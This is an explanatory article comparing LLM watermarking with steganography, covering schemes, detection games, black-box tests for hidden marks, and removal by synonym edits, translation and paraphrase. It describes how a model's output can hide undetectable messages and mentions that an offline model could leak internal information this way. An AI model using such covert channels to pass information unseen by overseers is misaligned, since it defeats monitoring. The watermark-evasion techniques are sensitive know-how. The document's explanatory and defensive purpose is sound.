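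Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee find a theoretical weakness in textGrain. They consider increasingly long texts of $n$ tokens in which only a share $n^{-p}$ of the tokens still carry the mark, and the model had a chance of only about $n^{-q}$ of choosing anything but its most likely token at each step. The Gumbel mark is detectable when $2p+q$ is below 1, and textGrain's when $p+q$ is below 1/2. With $p=0.2$ and $q=0.4$, only the Gumbel mark is detectable. In a text of 10,000 tokens, about 16% of the tokens would then still carry the mark, and the model would have had a 2.5% chance of departing from its most likely token at each step. The theorem applies to the limit of very long texts, so we can't conclude much from it about a 300-word essay. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace the weakness to textGrain's fixed number of columns. They rule out its entropy budget as the cause by constructing a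 toy scheme that removes equally little entropy and stays detectable.

Meta's system gets its variety from a mixture of keyed and fresh random numbers. Its first version, TextSeal, chose between two keys at each token with a coin flip. The detector could not identify which key had produced a given token, so it averaged the scores from both and lost half the signal. TextSeal2 merges the two keys' numbers into one and blends in fresh noise before choosing a token. The mixture can be adjusted from pure noise, which leaves no watermark, to the plain Gumbel method.

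TextSeal2 also handles a method many companies use to speed up their models, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them and replaces the first one it rejects. In Meta's experiments, the tokens that ended each round of drafting made up about a third of the text. Earlier schemes either left these tokens unmarked or marked them with a different key. TextSeal2 runs one more race on what remains of the draft's lanes, so they carry the same mark as the rest.

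### What the reader has to recompute

To find where a word lies on Alice's line, Bob must rebuild the line. This requires the model's probabilities at every position, so he needs the same model, the same prompt and the same text so far. Pang and Bai state this as an assumption of their scheme, and nearly all high-capacity steganography relies on it.

The company's detector needs only the text and the key. It can score "cold" without knowing what else the model might have written there, which is useful because the company rarely knows what a student asked the chatbot. Running a second model can still help. Sander and colleagues describe an option that estimates each token's entropy and gives less weight to the nearly forced ones. The text and key are enough because the detector only adds up many weak clues into a yes or a no, whereas Bob has to get every bit right.

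It is hard for Bob to recompute the same probabilities. *STEALTH* (Fleshman, 2026) tested Discop and arithmetic coding, a close relative of range coding, with models from three families. The receiver recovered every message by repeating the sender's computation exactly on the same kind of chip, but recovered none on a different graphics chip. Even with the same chip and the same model, a receiver who processed the finished text in one pass, instead of token by token, recovered at most 1.5% of the messages. Computers round decimals, so the result of a long sum depends on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. The probabilities differed by only about 1% per token, but one wrong interval corrupts everything decoded after it. With arithmetic coding and the same model, decoding went wrong after five to seven correct bits.

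Alice and Bob could calculate with more decimal places. This worked on Fleshman's hardware, but it was slow, and both of them had to do it. A warden with both an ordinary and a high-precision copy of the model can also tell the two kinds of comment apart once he has read enough of them.

Alternatively, Bob can avoid running the model. Lin and colleagues find such a scheme inside the publicly detectable watermark of Fairoze and colleagues. Alice has the model write a short stretch of text and computes its hash, a scrambled summary that is either 0 or 1. She repeats this until the hash matches the bit she wants to send, which takes two attempts on average. Bob only needs to compute the hashes. The payload is much smaller, because each bit takes a whole stretch with enough entropy to come out differently on a second attempt.

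Fleshman's own solution is the Gumbel race with keyed numbers that also depend on the message. Alice adds 16 check bits to a 32-bit message and splits the result into twelve four-bit chunks. Each chunk, scrambled together with all the earlier ones, sets the keyed numbers for certain words in the text. Bob tries all sixteen values for the first chunk. The words Alice wrote win nearly all their races if the value is right and lose many if it is wrong. Bob keeps the sixteen best partial guesses, repeats this for each later chunk, then picks the best guess whose check bits fit. If his probabilities differ slightly from Alice's, only the close races come out differently, and they don't affect the others.

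Bob recovered every message in these tests, including those run on a different chip and with a model from a different family. Of 600 messages, 37 needed a second comment under the news article that served as their cover, and none needed a third. Fleshman observes that Aaronson's watermark uses the same race with a fixed key and no payload.

### The price in bits per token

Every method that preserves the model's probabilities draws on the same entropy, so we can compare the entropy needed for a message with the entropy needed for a mark. Sander and colleagues prove that a distortion-free watermark cannot gain more evidence from a token than the entropy the key removes from it. Evidence can be measured in bits, like a payload. A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10 bits of evidence, because the chance of correctly predicting ten coin tosses in a row is about 1 in 1,000.

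A company that removes 0.28 bits from each token, as in the example with an 80% preference, needs at least 36 such tokens to catch nearly every marked text at that false-positive rate. With the plain Gumbel method on a model that averages 0.8 bits per token, the minimum is about 13. Practical detectors need considerably more, partly because they don't know the model's probabilities and so can't weight each clue ideally. Range coding on the same model could send about 10 bits of message in 13 tokens, but only to a reader who can run that model on the right prompt.

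### Turning steganography into a watermark

Lin and colleagues give a general method for turning a steganographic scheme into a watermark. The scheme must hide a short message in a block of fixed length, and the message must still be readable after small changes to the block. The company hides the same message, such as the single bit 1, in each block of an answer. Because a copied passage could begin anywhere in the answer, the detector slides a window one block long through the text, one step at a time, and flags the text if any window decodes to a message.

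If a student copies at least one whole block, with no more changes than the steganographic scheme tolerates, the detector will flag the text. If it didn't, the text would contain a near copy of a block that the scheme could not read, which the scheme's robustness rules out. The watermark also inherits the scheme's undetectability.

This recipe removes two of the three differences that Lin and colleagues list between steganography and watermarking. A message that never changes amounts to a yes or a no, and an answer can use as many fixed-length blocks as it needs. The third difference, steganography's lack of protection against false positives, remains. Bob decodes only letters that he expects to hold a message, so it does no harm if his method also extracts a meaningless number from an innocent letter. Range coding extracts a number from any text, so a detector that treated any number as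 a mark would flag every text.

The company could instead hide a fixed 20-bit pattern and flag only a window that produces it. A window of unwatermarked text matches by chance about once in a million times, so a text with 1,000 such windows would trigger a false alarm about once in a thousand times. A longer pattern lowers that rate but uses more of each block's entropy.

Range coding would also fail here because the detector doesn't have the prompt. Lin and colleagues use a scheme by Christ and Gunn that gets around this, which they describe for a model that writes its text in bits. (Any model can do so in principle, since 17 bits are enough to number a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.) The company first turns its message into a codeword, a longer string of bits with built-in redundancy. If the model gives the next bit a probability $p$ of being 1, and the codeword has the bit $c$ at that position,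 the program writes a 1 with probability

$$p+\min(p,1-p)\ \text{ if } c=1, \qquad p-\min(p,1-p)\ \text{ if } c=0$$

When $p$ is 0.5, the written bit always equals $c$. When $p$ is 0.9, the program always writes a 1 if $c=1$ and writes a 1 with probability 0.8 if $c=0$. Averaged over the two values of $c$, the probability of a 1 is still 0.9, and the written bit matches the codeword 60% of the time. When $p$ is 0.99, they match 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

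The finished text is therefore a noisy copy of the codeword, and the detector can recover the codeword from it without the prompt or the model. The code needs enough redundancy to correct both this noise and any later edits, so the scheme requires a model whose output has enough entropy. The codeword must also look random to anyone without the key, or its pattern would show in the text. Pseudorandom codes, which Christ and Gunn introduced, correct errors and look random without the key.

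Converting a watermark into steganography is also simple. Alice and Bob share two watermark keys, and Alice marks each paragraph with the first key to send a 0 or the second to send a 1. Bob checks which key matches each paragraph. This sends only one bit per paragraph, but Bob doesn't need the model, and the message survives any edits that the watermark survives.

### Marks that identify a user

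*ArcMark* (Gilani, Long et al., 2026) calls a watermark that only flags text "zero-bit" and one that encodes a longer message "multi-bit". The message could be a user number, which takes 20 bits for a million customers. If a company instead gives each customer a separate key, each key needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in a billion to keep the overall rate at 1 in 1,000. That takes 30 bits of evidence instead of 10, which at 0.28 bits per token raises the minimum text length from 36 tokens to about 108.

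If the company writes the user number into the text, it doesn't have to run a million tests, but it still needs the extra evidence. A simple way to do this is to divide the vocabulary into four colours instead of the two used in the green-list method. Each colour stands for one value of a two-bit digit, and ten of these digits make up the user number. The key assigns every position in the text to one of the ten digits, and the program favours tokens of the colour that matches the user's digit. In a 200-token answer, each digit gets about 20 tokens. Chance would put about five of them in each colour, so if 12 are blue, the detector reads the digit as the value blue stands for.

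This method affects customers unequally when few words fit. In the sentence about Newton's *Principia*, only "Mathematica" fits, and that word has one colour. A customer whose digit matches that colour gets the right word and a correct signal, while everyone else gets either a worse word or a wrong signal.

A fairer method divides the interval from 0 to 1 into four equal parts instead of dividing the vocabulary. The program draws its random number from the part that represents the user's digit, so each digit gets a quarter of the probability, whatever the words are. But to find out which part a word came from, the company's detector has to know the model's probabilities, as Bob does.

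ArcMark and textGrain both use optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the best way to match one distribution to another. Their purposes differ, because textGrain does not carry a user number. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI says its mark cannot identify the user.

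## Hidden from whom: readers, statisticians and repeated queries

A marked answer or a stegotext can read naturally and still be easy to spot for someone who counts words. Suppose a company's key favours "grey", so that its model writes "grey" in 88% of weather reports and "overcast" in 12%, instead of 50% each. Someone who reads one report notices nothing, because "grey" is a sensible word, but anyone who collects a hundred reports and compares them with the output of an unmarked copy of the model will see the difference.

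A signal can therefore be hidden from a reader but not from a statistician. A distortion-free mark is also hidden from a statistician who sees only one answer, because that answer has the same distribution as an unmarked one, averaged over all possible keys. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) describes this as a game in which the observer can question the unmarked model without limit but sees only one text that may be marked. For a mark to be undetectable, the observer must be unable to tell the marked model from the unmarked one even after asking the marked model any number of questions, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers.

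### Measuring the warden's evidence

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's job as a choice between two explanations for a letter. Let $P_C(x)$ be the probability that Alice writes the letter $x$ when she has nothing to hide, and $P_S(x)$ the probability that she writes it when she is hiding a message. The relative entropy between cover text and stegotext is

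$$D(P_C\|P_S)=\sum_x P_C(x)\log_2\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

This is the average evidence of Alice's innocence, in bits, that the warden gets from an innocent letter. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Cachin calls that perfect security, by analogy with Claude Shannon's perfect secrecy for ciphers, because the letter then gives the warden no evidence either way and he can only guess.

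If the relative entropy is at most a small number $\varepsilon$, the warden can do a little better than guessing. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that he accuses an innocent Alice and $\beta$ the chance that he misses a hidden message. Cachin shows that

$$\alpha\log_2\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}+(1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}\le\varepsilon$$

If the warden never accuses an innocent person, this simplifies to $\beta\ge 2^{-\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, he misses at least 93% of stegotexts.

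For example, suppose Alice's method makes her write "grey" 52% of the time instead of 50%. Each such choice adds about 0.0012 bits of relative entropy, so a letter with a hundred independent choices has about 0.12 bits. A warden who accepts one wrong accusation in a hundred will miss at least 89% of these letters. But if he judges ten letters together, the guaranteed miss rate falls to 42%. After a hundred letters it is close to zero, and a warden who counts how often "grey" appears will catch Alice about 95% of the time.

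Cruder methods fail much sooner. The code table that makes Alice write "cold" half the time, when the model would write it 10% of the time, adds 0.53 bits to Cachin's measure at a single choice, more than four whole letters written with the subtler method. Yan and colleagues list several recent schemes that score zero on that measure at every token, including Discop and the rotated form of range coding. Meteor does not, although its designers proved it secure in a weaker sense.

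### Wardens with limited computing power

A relative entropy of exactly zero requires truly random numbers. In practice, Alice and Bob stretch a short key with a pseudorandom function, so a warden with unlimited computing power could try every key until one fitted their letters. A 128-bit key has about $3\times10^{38}$ possible values, so no real warden could do this. Zhao and colleagues define undetectability only against efficient observers because nobody can achieve it against unlimited ones.

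In 2002, Hopper and colleagues defined secrecy for steganography in the same way, as a game played by the warden. He first collects as many innocent letters as he likes. Then he sends messages of his choice to a box, which either hides each message in a stegotext, using a key he doesn't know, or ignores it and returns an innocent letter of the same length. The warden has to guess which of the two the box is doing. The system is secret if no efficient warden does noticeably better than chance. The test is demanding because the warden chooses the hidden messages himself.

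They proved that steganography can pass the test if one-way functions exist. In one of their constructions, Alice encrypts her plan and then, as in the hash-based scheme, redraws each passage until a public function of it gives the next encrypted bit. Suppose the function gives 1 for passages whose probabilities add up to exactly one half. If the encrypted bits were coin tosses, Alice's passages would have the same distribution as ordinary ones. The warden can therefore win only by telling the cipher's output from coin tosses, and one-way functions are enough to build a cipher that prevents this.

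### The same question twice

A distortion-free watermark offers much less protection, because its promise covers one answer and averages over keys, while a company normally uses one key for many answers. In the soup example from the Gumbel method, the keyed numbers made "cold" win. Over all possible keys, "cold" wins a quarter of the time, exactly as often as it should. Under this key it wins every time. Someone who asks for the sentence ten times gets "The soup today was cold" ten times. An unmarked model would write the same word ten times in a row with a probability of only

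$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{10}+\left(\tfrac14\right)^{10}+2\left(\tfrac18\right)^{10}\approx 0.001$$

The observer doesn't have to repeat the whole question, since ten different restaurant reviews that all contain "The soup today was" show the same pattern. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) illustrates the point with an extreme case, a distortion-free watermark whose answers don't vary at all.

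A watermark that leaves more of the word choice to chance takes more repeated queries to detect. In the textGrain example with a 28% entropy budget, the program writes the favoured word 80% of the time, so a hundred repetitions would contain it about 80 times instead of 50. With one round of SynthID-Text, it would appear about 75 times. SynthID-Text also leaves a word unmarked when its context has already occurred in the same answer, but the published code starts each answer with an empty record of contexts, so this doesn't help against someone who repeats the query.

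### A fresh seed for every answer

A company could avoid the leak by numbering its answers and feeding each number into the pseudorandom function, so that every draw is new. Alice and Bob can do this with a shared counter, as in another of Hopper and colleagues' constructions. But a company checking an essay doesn't know its number. Printing the number in the essay would be impractical, so the detector would have to try the number of every answer the model has ever generated.

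*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) solves this by using the opening of each answer as its number. The program writes the opening with ordinary random draws and adds up $\log_2(1/p)$ for each token, where $p$ is the token's probability. When the total reaches a threshold, say 128 bits, the program feeds the opening into the pseudorandom function, together with the key and the position of each later token. Any particular opening then has a probability of at most $2^{-128}$. Even if a billion people asked the same question, the chance that any two of them got the same opening would be below 1 in $10^{20}$. The detector doesn't know where the opening ends, so it tries every place and checks whether the rest of the text fits.

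An observer might instead ask questions that have only one sensible answer, hoping the mark will force a strange word. This fails too, because the total never reaches the threshold, so the program never adds a mark. Christ and colleagues point out that Hopper and colleagues' definition, applied to watermarks, amounts to undetectability. They add that the older steganographic schemes needed assumptions about entropy, because those schemes draw samples without knowing their probabilities and can't tell when there is too little choice to hide anything. Christ and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, their own mark stays undetectable for any model and any questions.

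This scheme leaves the opening of each answer unmarked. If a model averages 0.8 bits of entropy per token, it takes about 160 tokens to reach a threshold of 128 bits, so an answer shorter than that carries no mark. The pseudorandom codes that Christ and Gunn introduced in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) do not need an unmarked opening. The company draws a fresh codeword for each answer, and the detector can recognise any of them.

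*Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) adapts Christ and colleagues' method to carry a payload. Alice sends the message one bit at a time by feeding the current bit into the pseudorandom function. Bob keeps one running score for 0 and another for 1. When either score passes a threshold, he records that bit and moves on to the next. Alice can compute the same scores while the model writes, so she knows where Bob will move on and can correct chance errors. Bob needs the key but neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities.

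Under reasonable assumptions about entropy, which Zamir checked by experiment, the payload grows in proportion to the length of the text. The rate can be low in practice. In one example, Llama 2 wrote a long email asking a professor for an easier exam, and the text hid 10 bits that spelled the user's initials. Without the key, nobody can efficiently tell such an answer from an ordinary one, whatever the payload. Zamir notes that a model running offline could use this to leak internal information through answers that look ordinary.

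### Finding a watermark without the key

The popular watermarks are much easier to find. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents tests for an outsider who can only send questions to a model and read its answers. The outsider has no unmarked copy of the model, and so can't know that "grey" ought to appear half the time, so each test compares the model's answers with one another.

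In one test for green-list marks, researchers asked the model to complete a phrase such as "I bought", followed by a row of identical digits, with one of four fruits. They used ten opening phrases and nine digits, and collected 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations. The green list depends on the last few tokens, which are digits, so changing the digit changes the list but changing the opening phrase does not. If a digit pushes the model towards the same fruit after all ten phrases, the model is probably marked. To measure the strength of the pattern, they shuffled the results 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled results showed a pattern at least as strong.

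Another test looks for too little variety. In one family of watermarks, the company has a long list of keyed numbers, and each answer starts at a random place in it. If the list has $k$ starting places, $n$ requests with the same prompt produce on average

$$k\left(1-\left(1-\frac1k\right)^n\right)$$

different answers. With 256 places, a thousand requests give only about 251 different answers, and with 2,048 they give about 791. An unmarked model almost never repeats itself when it continues "This is the story of" for 50 tokens or more.

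The remaining test detects programs that store contexts between answers and leave repeated ones unmarked. The outsider makes the model copy a rare string before choosing between two fruits. After the first request, the program has already stored the string, so it leaves the choice unmarked and the model picks each fruit with its true probability. The outsider then repeats the request with the memory cleared each time, for example by waiting until the program clears it. If the share of each fruit differs between the two sets of requests, the program was marking the text.

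In the typical run on open models, each test detected the kind of watermark it was built for and did not flag unmarked models. Gloaguen and colleagues estimated that the green-list test costs under $3 and each of the others under 30 cents. They found no evidence of a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. The tests don't cover every possible watermark, and Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that Christ and colleagues' method might evade them, although they did not consider that method practical yet. They also tested a Gumbel watermark that borrows the method's idea, and it was harder to detect but also weaker.

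In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran the digit-and-fruit test in September 2026 on Claude Fable 5.1, a better test case because Anthropic says it is marked. None of the test's ten versions found a mark. An experiment on a small open model with SynthID-Text showed one way this could happen. The published test easily found the mark at first. Desyatirikov then changed the watermarking program so that its memory of earlier contexts included the user's prompt. The test no longer found the mark, although the program was still marking text. The test makes the model copy its digits from the prompt, so the altered program treated them as a repeated context and left the fruit unmarked.

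Desyatirikov then wrote a forty-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked the model to write it without them, so that the compact number would be new to the program. Only the last digit varied. On Fable, the share of the favourite fruit differed by 57 percentage points between the highest and lowest final digits, after adjusting for the opening phrase. The difference was 7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12 for Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic then listed as unmarked.

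This result was inconclusive under the study's own rules, even though it looks convincing. Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and it refused more often for some digits than for others, which could distort the counts. An unmarked open model also showed a difference of 59 points on the same kind of test, only because its choice of fruit varied with the digit.

Better evidence came in November, when Anthropic listed the two other models as marked. Desyatirikov repeated the test, this time with no refusals. Sonnet 5's difference had risen from 12 points to 47, and its pattern across the digits closely matched Fable's. Haiku 4.5, though also marked, still showed almost no difference. The change in Sonnet 5 is hard to explain without a watermark, but only Anthropic's detector could confirm that a particular answer carries one.

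An outside auditor would find the watermark easier to detect with the company's help. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) proposes that the company let an accredited auditor request both marked and unmarked answers, without giving the auditor the key. The auditor then checks which group a disputed text resembles. This could help the person who doesn't want to send a medical summary to the company, but it works only if the mark can be detected without the key. With an undetectable watermark, the two groups would look the same to any efficient auditor.

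### Whether a watermark needs secrecy

A company that announces its watermark may not need the watermark to be undetectable. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* says that undetectability is essential for steganography but that its necessity in watermarking "is less clear". A company might accept a noticeable change in the text if the quality stayed good.

Fairoze and colleagues separate quality from secrecy most clearly. Anybody with their public key can detect the watermark, so it can't be secret from the public. They still require that nobody without the key can efficiently tell marked text from unmarked text, and the reason they give is that the watermark should not make the text worse. They call this property distortion-freeness, although it covers many queries and is essentially what Christ and colleagues call undetectability.

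Christ and colleagues also noticed that a watermark can stop being hidden without affecting the quality of the text. If a company publishes the secret key of an undetectable watermark, anyone can run the detector and find the mark, but the text is as good as before unless the measure of quality depends on the key.

The reason to require undetectability anyway is that nobody can list, let alone test, everything people do with a language model. A company that checks its watermarked model on essays and summaries may miss a loss of quality in poems or computer code. Undetectability protects those uses, including ones nobody has thought of. Lin and colleagues make it a core requirement because they regard it as the strongest notion of preserved quality, and *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) gives the same reason.

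This argument is strong against settling for distortion-freeness alone. Someone who asks a chatbot for ten names for a café and gets the same name ten times has received a worse service, even if each answer was a perfectly good sample. But it doesn't show that every noticeable mark is harmful. A shift that a patient outsider can find with 9,000 questions about fruit may make no difference to anyone who isn't looking for it. (Strictly, undetectability also allows something that perfect distortion-freeness forbids, which is a tiny change to a single answer that no efficient test can find.)

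### Whether the model's writing is an innocent cover

Alice's whole purpose is secrecy, and her proofs compare her letters with an assumed model of ordinary writing. Cachin points out that if ordinary letters were strings of random bits, a message encrypted with a one-time pad (a random key as long as the message) would be perfectly secure steganography, because it is also a string of random bits. But no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. Although the proof is correct, the warden would still punish Alice because its assumption about ordinary letters is false.

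Hopper and colleagues assume that Alice can draw as many independent samples of innocent writing as she needs, and they call this assumption the weakest point of all their constructions. A person can't write the same letter afresh twenty times without remembering the earlier versions. A language model can produce independent samples, but the innocent writing is then the model's rather than a person's. The proof then shows that the warden can't tell a stegotext from the model's ordinary output, but not that this output looks like a prisoner's letter.

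Suppose prisoners write "grey" 60% of the time where the model writes it 50%. Alice's letters have a relative entropy of zero compared with the model, but about 0.03 bits per choice compared with the other prisoners' letters. If each letter had 200 such choices, a warden willing to wrongly flag one in a hundred of the other prisoners' letters could catch about two thirds of Alice's. He would know only that a model wrote them, so he couldn't tell Alice from a prisoner who used the model to improve a love letter. If many prisoners write with chatbots, the warden can't punish them all, but if nobody else does, a letter in a chatbot's style is suspicious whatever it contains.

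A company doesn't have this problem with its watermark, because the text it wants to match is its own model's unmarked output.

Research on detecting stegotext lags behind research on producing it. Yan and colleagues count 148 methods for hiding messages in text and 60 for detecting them. The detectors in their survey are neural networks trained to separate stegotexts from ordinary text, often film reviews, tweets or news. The five that researchers use most often to test new hiding schemes date from 2019 and 2020, and Yan and colleagues find that detectors built on large language models are still rare. A new scheme that evades the older detectors has therefore not been tested against the best ones available. If a scheme keeps the model's probabilities exactly, no detector can separate its stegotexts from the same model's ordinary text, but a detector trained on human writing could still learn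 to recognise the model's style.

The warden also knows things that aren't in the letters. Cachin allows for this by making the probabilities depend on outside information that everyone shares, such as the news or the local weather. Without that information, the model may treat "The weather today was cold and grey" as a very likely sentence even during a heatwave, when it would be very odd to write. Alice can put the real weather into her prompt, but with range coding Bob then has to guess the exact prompt to read the message. Zamir's scheme doesn't require Bob to know the prompt, so Alice can include as much of this information as she likes.

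## Removing a hidden signal by editing and paraphrase

A hidden signal usually depends on the exact words of a message, so replacing a word with a synonym can destroy the signal while keeping the meaning an ordinary reader needs. An American postal censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram could disrupt a code this way without finding it or even knowing that it was there.

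A student who replaces words in a chatbot's essay can damage its watermark, just as a censor can damage a hidden message by rewording the text that carries it. The edit is an attack on the company's watermark in the student's case, but the censor uses it to defend the state.

### One changed word spoils several tests

Most detectors compute a number for each token from the key and the few tokens before it. Suppose the rule uses the last four words, and the chatbot wrote "The soup today was cold but the bread was fresh". If the student changes "cold" to "chilly", the detector computes a number for "chilly" that had no influence on the student's choice. It also gets the wrong numbers for "but", "the", "bread" and the second "was", because "cold" was one of the four words before each of them. The number for "fresh" is correct, so one change spoils five tests. The results of those tests become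 random, as in unmarked text, but they don't count against the mark.

A word's test survives only if the word and the four before it are all unchanged. If an editor changes each word with probability $q$, independently of the others, the share of tests that survive is

$$(1-q)^5$$

After changes to 10% of the words this is $0.9^5\approx 0.59$, and after changes to 25% it is $0.75^5\approx 0.24$. A rule that uses fewer preceding words loses less:

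| Preceding words used | 10% of words changed | 25% changed | 50% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 1 | 81% | 56% | 25% |
| 2 | 73% | 42% | 13% |
| 4 | 59% | 24% | 3% |

A 200-token passage with 160 green tokens has a $z$ of about 8.5. Editing shrinks the surplus of green tokens but not the chance variation, so $z$ is proportional to the share of tests that survive. With a four-word rule, $z$ drops to about 5 after 10% of the words change, and to about 2 after 25%, well below the threshold of 4. To get back to 8.5, the passage would have to be about three times as long in the first case and eighteen times as long in the second.

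Real edits are not independent. Someone who rewrites one paragraph out of four changes about 25% of the words but leaves nearly 75% of the tests intact, because the changed words are adjacent and spoil mostly the same tests. Evenly spaced changes spoil more tests than random ones, and changing every tenth word spoils half of them.

A company could make its watermark more robust to edits by using the same green list at every position, regardless of the preceding words. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* describes this version of the green-list method, called Unigram. A changed word then spoils one test instead of two, and the watermark is provably twice as robust to edits. But a fixed list is easier to discover, since the same words appear too often in every answer.

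### Hidden messages break sooner

Edits harm Alice and Bob much more than the company. With range coding, one change by the censor corrupts everything after it. If the censor changes 10% of the tokens at random, a 22-token message from GPT-2 has about a 10% chance of arriving intact. A newer model needs 160 tokens, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 20 million.

In Anderson's version of the hash-based scheme, each sentence of a letter carries one bit. If the censor rewords a sentence, only that bit is at risk, and half the time the new sentence gives the right bit anyway. But if the censor changes 10% of the words, a 15-word sentence has only a 21% chance of staying unchanged. Bob would then read about 60% of the bits correctly, against 50% for guessing. Anderson says that in images, too, an active warden can disrupt a hidden bit more easily when it depends on more of the cover.

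Alice can protect the message by repeating it. *STEAD* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at each step instead of writing from left to right. The words filled in during one step don't depend on one another, so Alice puts the same bits into all of them, and uses only steps that fill at least three suitable positions. Bob takes a majority vote, works out which words the censor must have changed, and restores them before he decodes the next step. If the censor adds or deletes words, Bob also searches nearby positions for the missing word.

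Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms made ordinary schemes fail almost entirely, while STEAD's correct extraction rate stayed above 80%. That robustness limited STEAD's payload to between 33 and 84 bits per thousand tokens, around 1% of the available entropy, so a 128-bit message needs at least 1,500 tokens.

### Light edits

The simplest attack on a watermark is to replace words with synonyms. OpenAI tested its textGrain mark on 400-token English answers to questions from ELI5, a dataset drawn from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026), the detector found the mark in about 92% of the unedited passages, 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and 17% after they replaced 25%. Xiang Li, one of textGrain's designers, explains in Desmarais's *AI Text Watermarking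 May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* that, as in the arithmetic above, the mark depends on preceding tokens, so one changed word can disrupt it at several positions.

We can roughly compare these results with the table if we assume that the detector's scores follow a bell curve and its threshold allows 1% false positives. If the rule used four preceding words, a mark found 92% of the time before editing would be found about 45% of the time after 10% of the words change, and 7% after 25%. With two preceding words, the figures would be 65% and 23%, much closer to OpenAI's. This doesn't establish how many words textGrain uses, because the calculation ignores that some passages carry a much stronger mark than others and survive more editing.

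Some marks withstand synonym replacement better than others. *VOW* (2026) introduces a green-list mark that lets an auditor check a text without showing it to the model's provider, and compares it with several older marks. The attack replaced 30% of eligible words, including nouns and verbs, with synonyms suggested by a small language model. At a false-positive rate of 1%, VOW, the older green-list marks and one other still reached detection rates above 85% when the text was long enough. VOW kept more of the signal when it used one preceding word than when it used four, as expected from the arithmetic.

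That strength came with lower text quality. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and VOW's marked passages scored 5.2, against 3.4 for unmarked text. textGrain starts with a weaker signal because of its entropy budget. The publicly detectable mark of Fairoze and colleagues, which hides a digital signature in the text, failed the synonym test completely because a signature with damaged bits can no longer be verified.

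Adding words can damage a watermark more than deleting them. *Look It Up* (2026) tests a watermark that carries a payload against an attacker who may change 10% of the tokens. The watermark held up reasonably well against deletions and light paraphrasing, but after insertions the detector more often read the wrong payload. If the payload is a user number, a wrong reading is worse than a missed detection because the number may belong to another customer.

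A remover can also leave every marked word unchanged and surround the passage with unmarked text. If the 200-token passage with 160 green tokens sits inside a 2,000-token report, the surplus of green tokens is still 60 but the chance variation more than triples, so $z$ falls from 8.5 to 2.7. Anthropic warns that its detector may miss Claude's mark in text mixed with other writing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

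This kind of dilution is easier to counter than rewording, because the marked passage is still there. The detector in Sander, Chang and colleagues' *TextSeal* (2026) searches for stretches with a strong signal instead of computing a single score for the whole document. It still detected the watermark with high confidence when the marked text made up only a tenth of the document. Because the search runs many tests, each needs a stricter threshold.

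### Translation

Translation changes nearly every word. If a student has an English essay translated into French, the detector looks up numbers for French tokens that the chatbot never chose, and none of the original tests remain intact. Translating the essay back into English restores some of the original words, but rarely in long enough runs for a watermarking rule that depends on the four preceding words.

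OpenAI said in 2024 that the watermark it developed before textGrain, and never released, survived light paraphrase but not translation, rewriting by another model, or having the model insert special characters between words and then deleting them. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reports that OpenAI considered these workarounds "trivial". *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (2025) tested Google's SynthID-Text against synonyms, rearranged passages, paraphrase, and translation into another language and back. Detection accuracy dropped sharply even when the paraphrase was light.

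Many people translate a text without meaning to remove a hidden signal. A company's report might go through a chatbot, a translator, a human editor and a summariser. If two rounds of editing each leave 59% of the tests intact, and their effects are independent, 35% survive both. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* that most experiments apply one change at a time, and that nobody knows how well those results predict the effect of several changes in a row.

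### Paraphrase by an unmarked model

A student can use a language model to reword a whole essay in seconds and keep most of its meaning. If that model also watermarks its output, the student only replaces one company's watermark with another's.

A small model can paraphrase watermarked text well enough to evade detection. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) generated 30 marked texts with each of three methods: the green-list method, Unigram and an open-source version of SynthID-Text. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then paraphrased each text up to 15 times. They kept only paraphrases that differed enough in wording and scored high on an automatic measure of similar meaning. Among paraphrases of texts that the detector had originally flagged, all 100 escaped detection for the green-list method, all 41 for Unigram, and 58 of 59 for SynthID-Text.

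These numbers are less decisive than they look. Before any paraphrase, the detectors found the mark in only 9 of the 30 green-list texts, 5 of the Unigram texts and 6 of the SynthID-Text ones. The 200 paraphrases therefore came from at most 20 originals, and the marks were already weak. The experiment shows that a small model can remove a weak mark, but not whether it can remove a strong one.

Paraphrase also defeated stronger watermarks in other tests. Tamim and Khan cite WaterPark, a 2025 benchmark that tried 12 kinds of attack on 10 watermarks. Moderate paraphrase cut the detection rate for SynthID-Text from 99.8% to 49.8%, and a single rewrite by ChatGPT cut the rate for every watermark to below 30%. The results also depended on which model had written the text. Under the same attack, the detector caught 86% of texts with a green-list watermark from one model and 33% from another.

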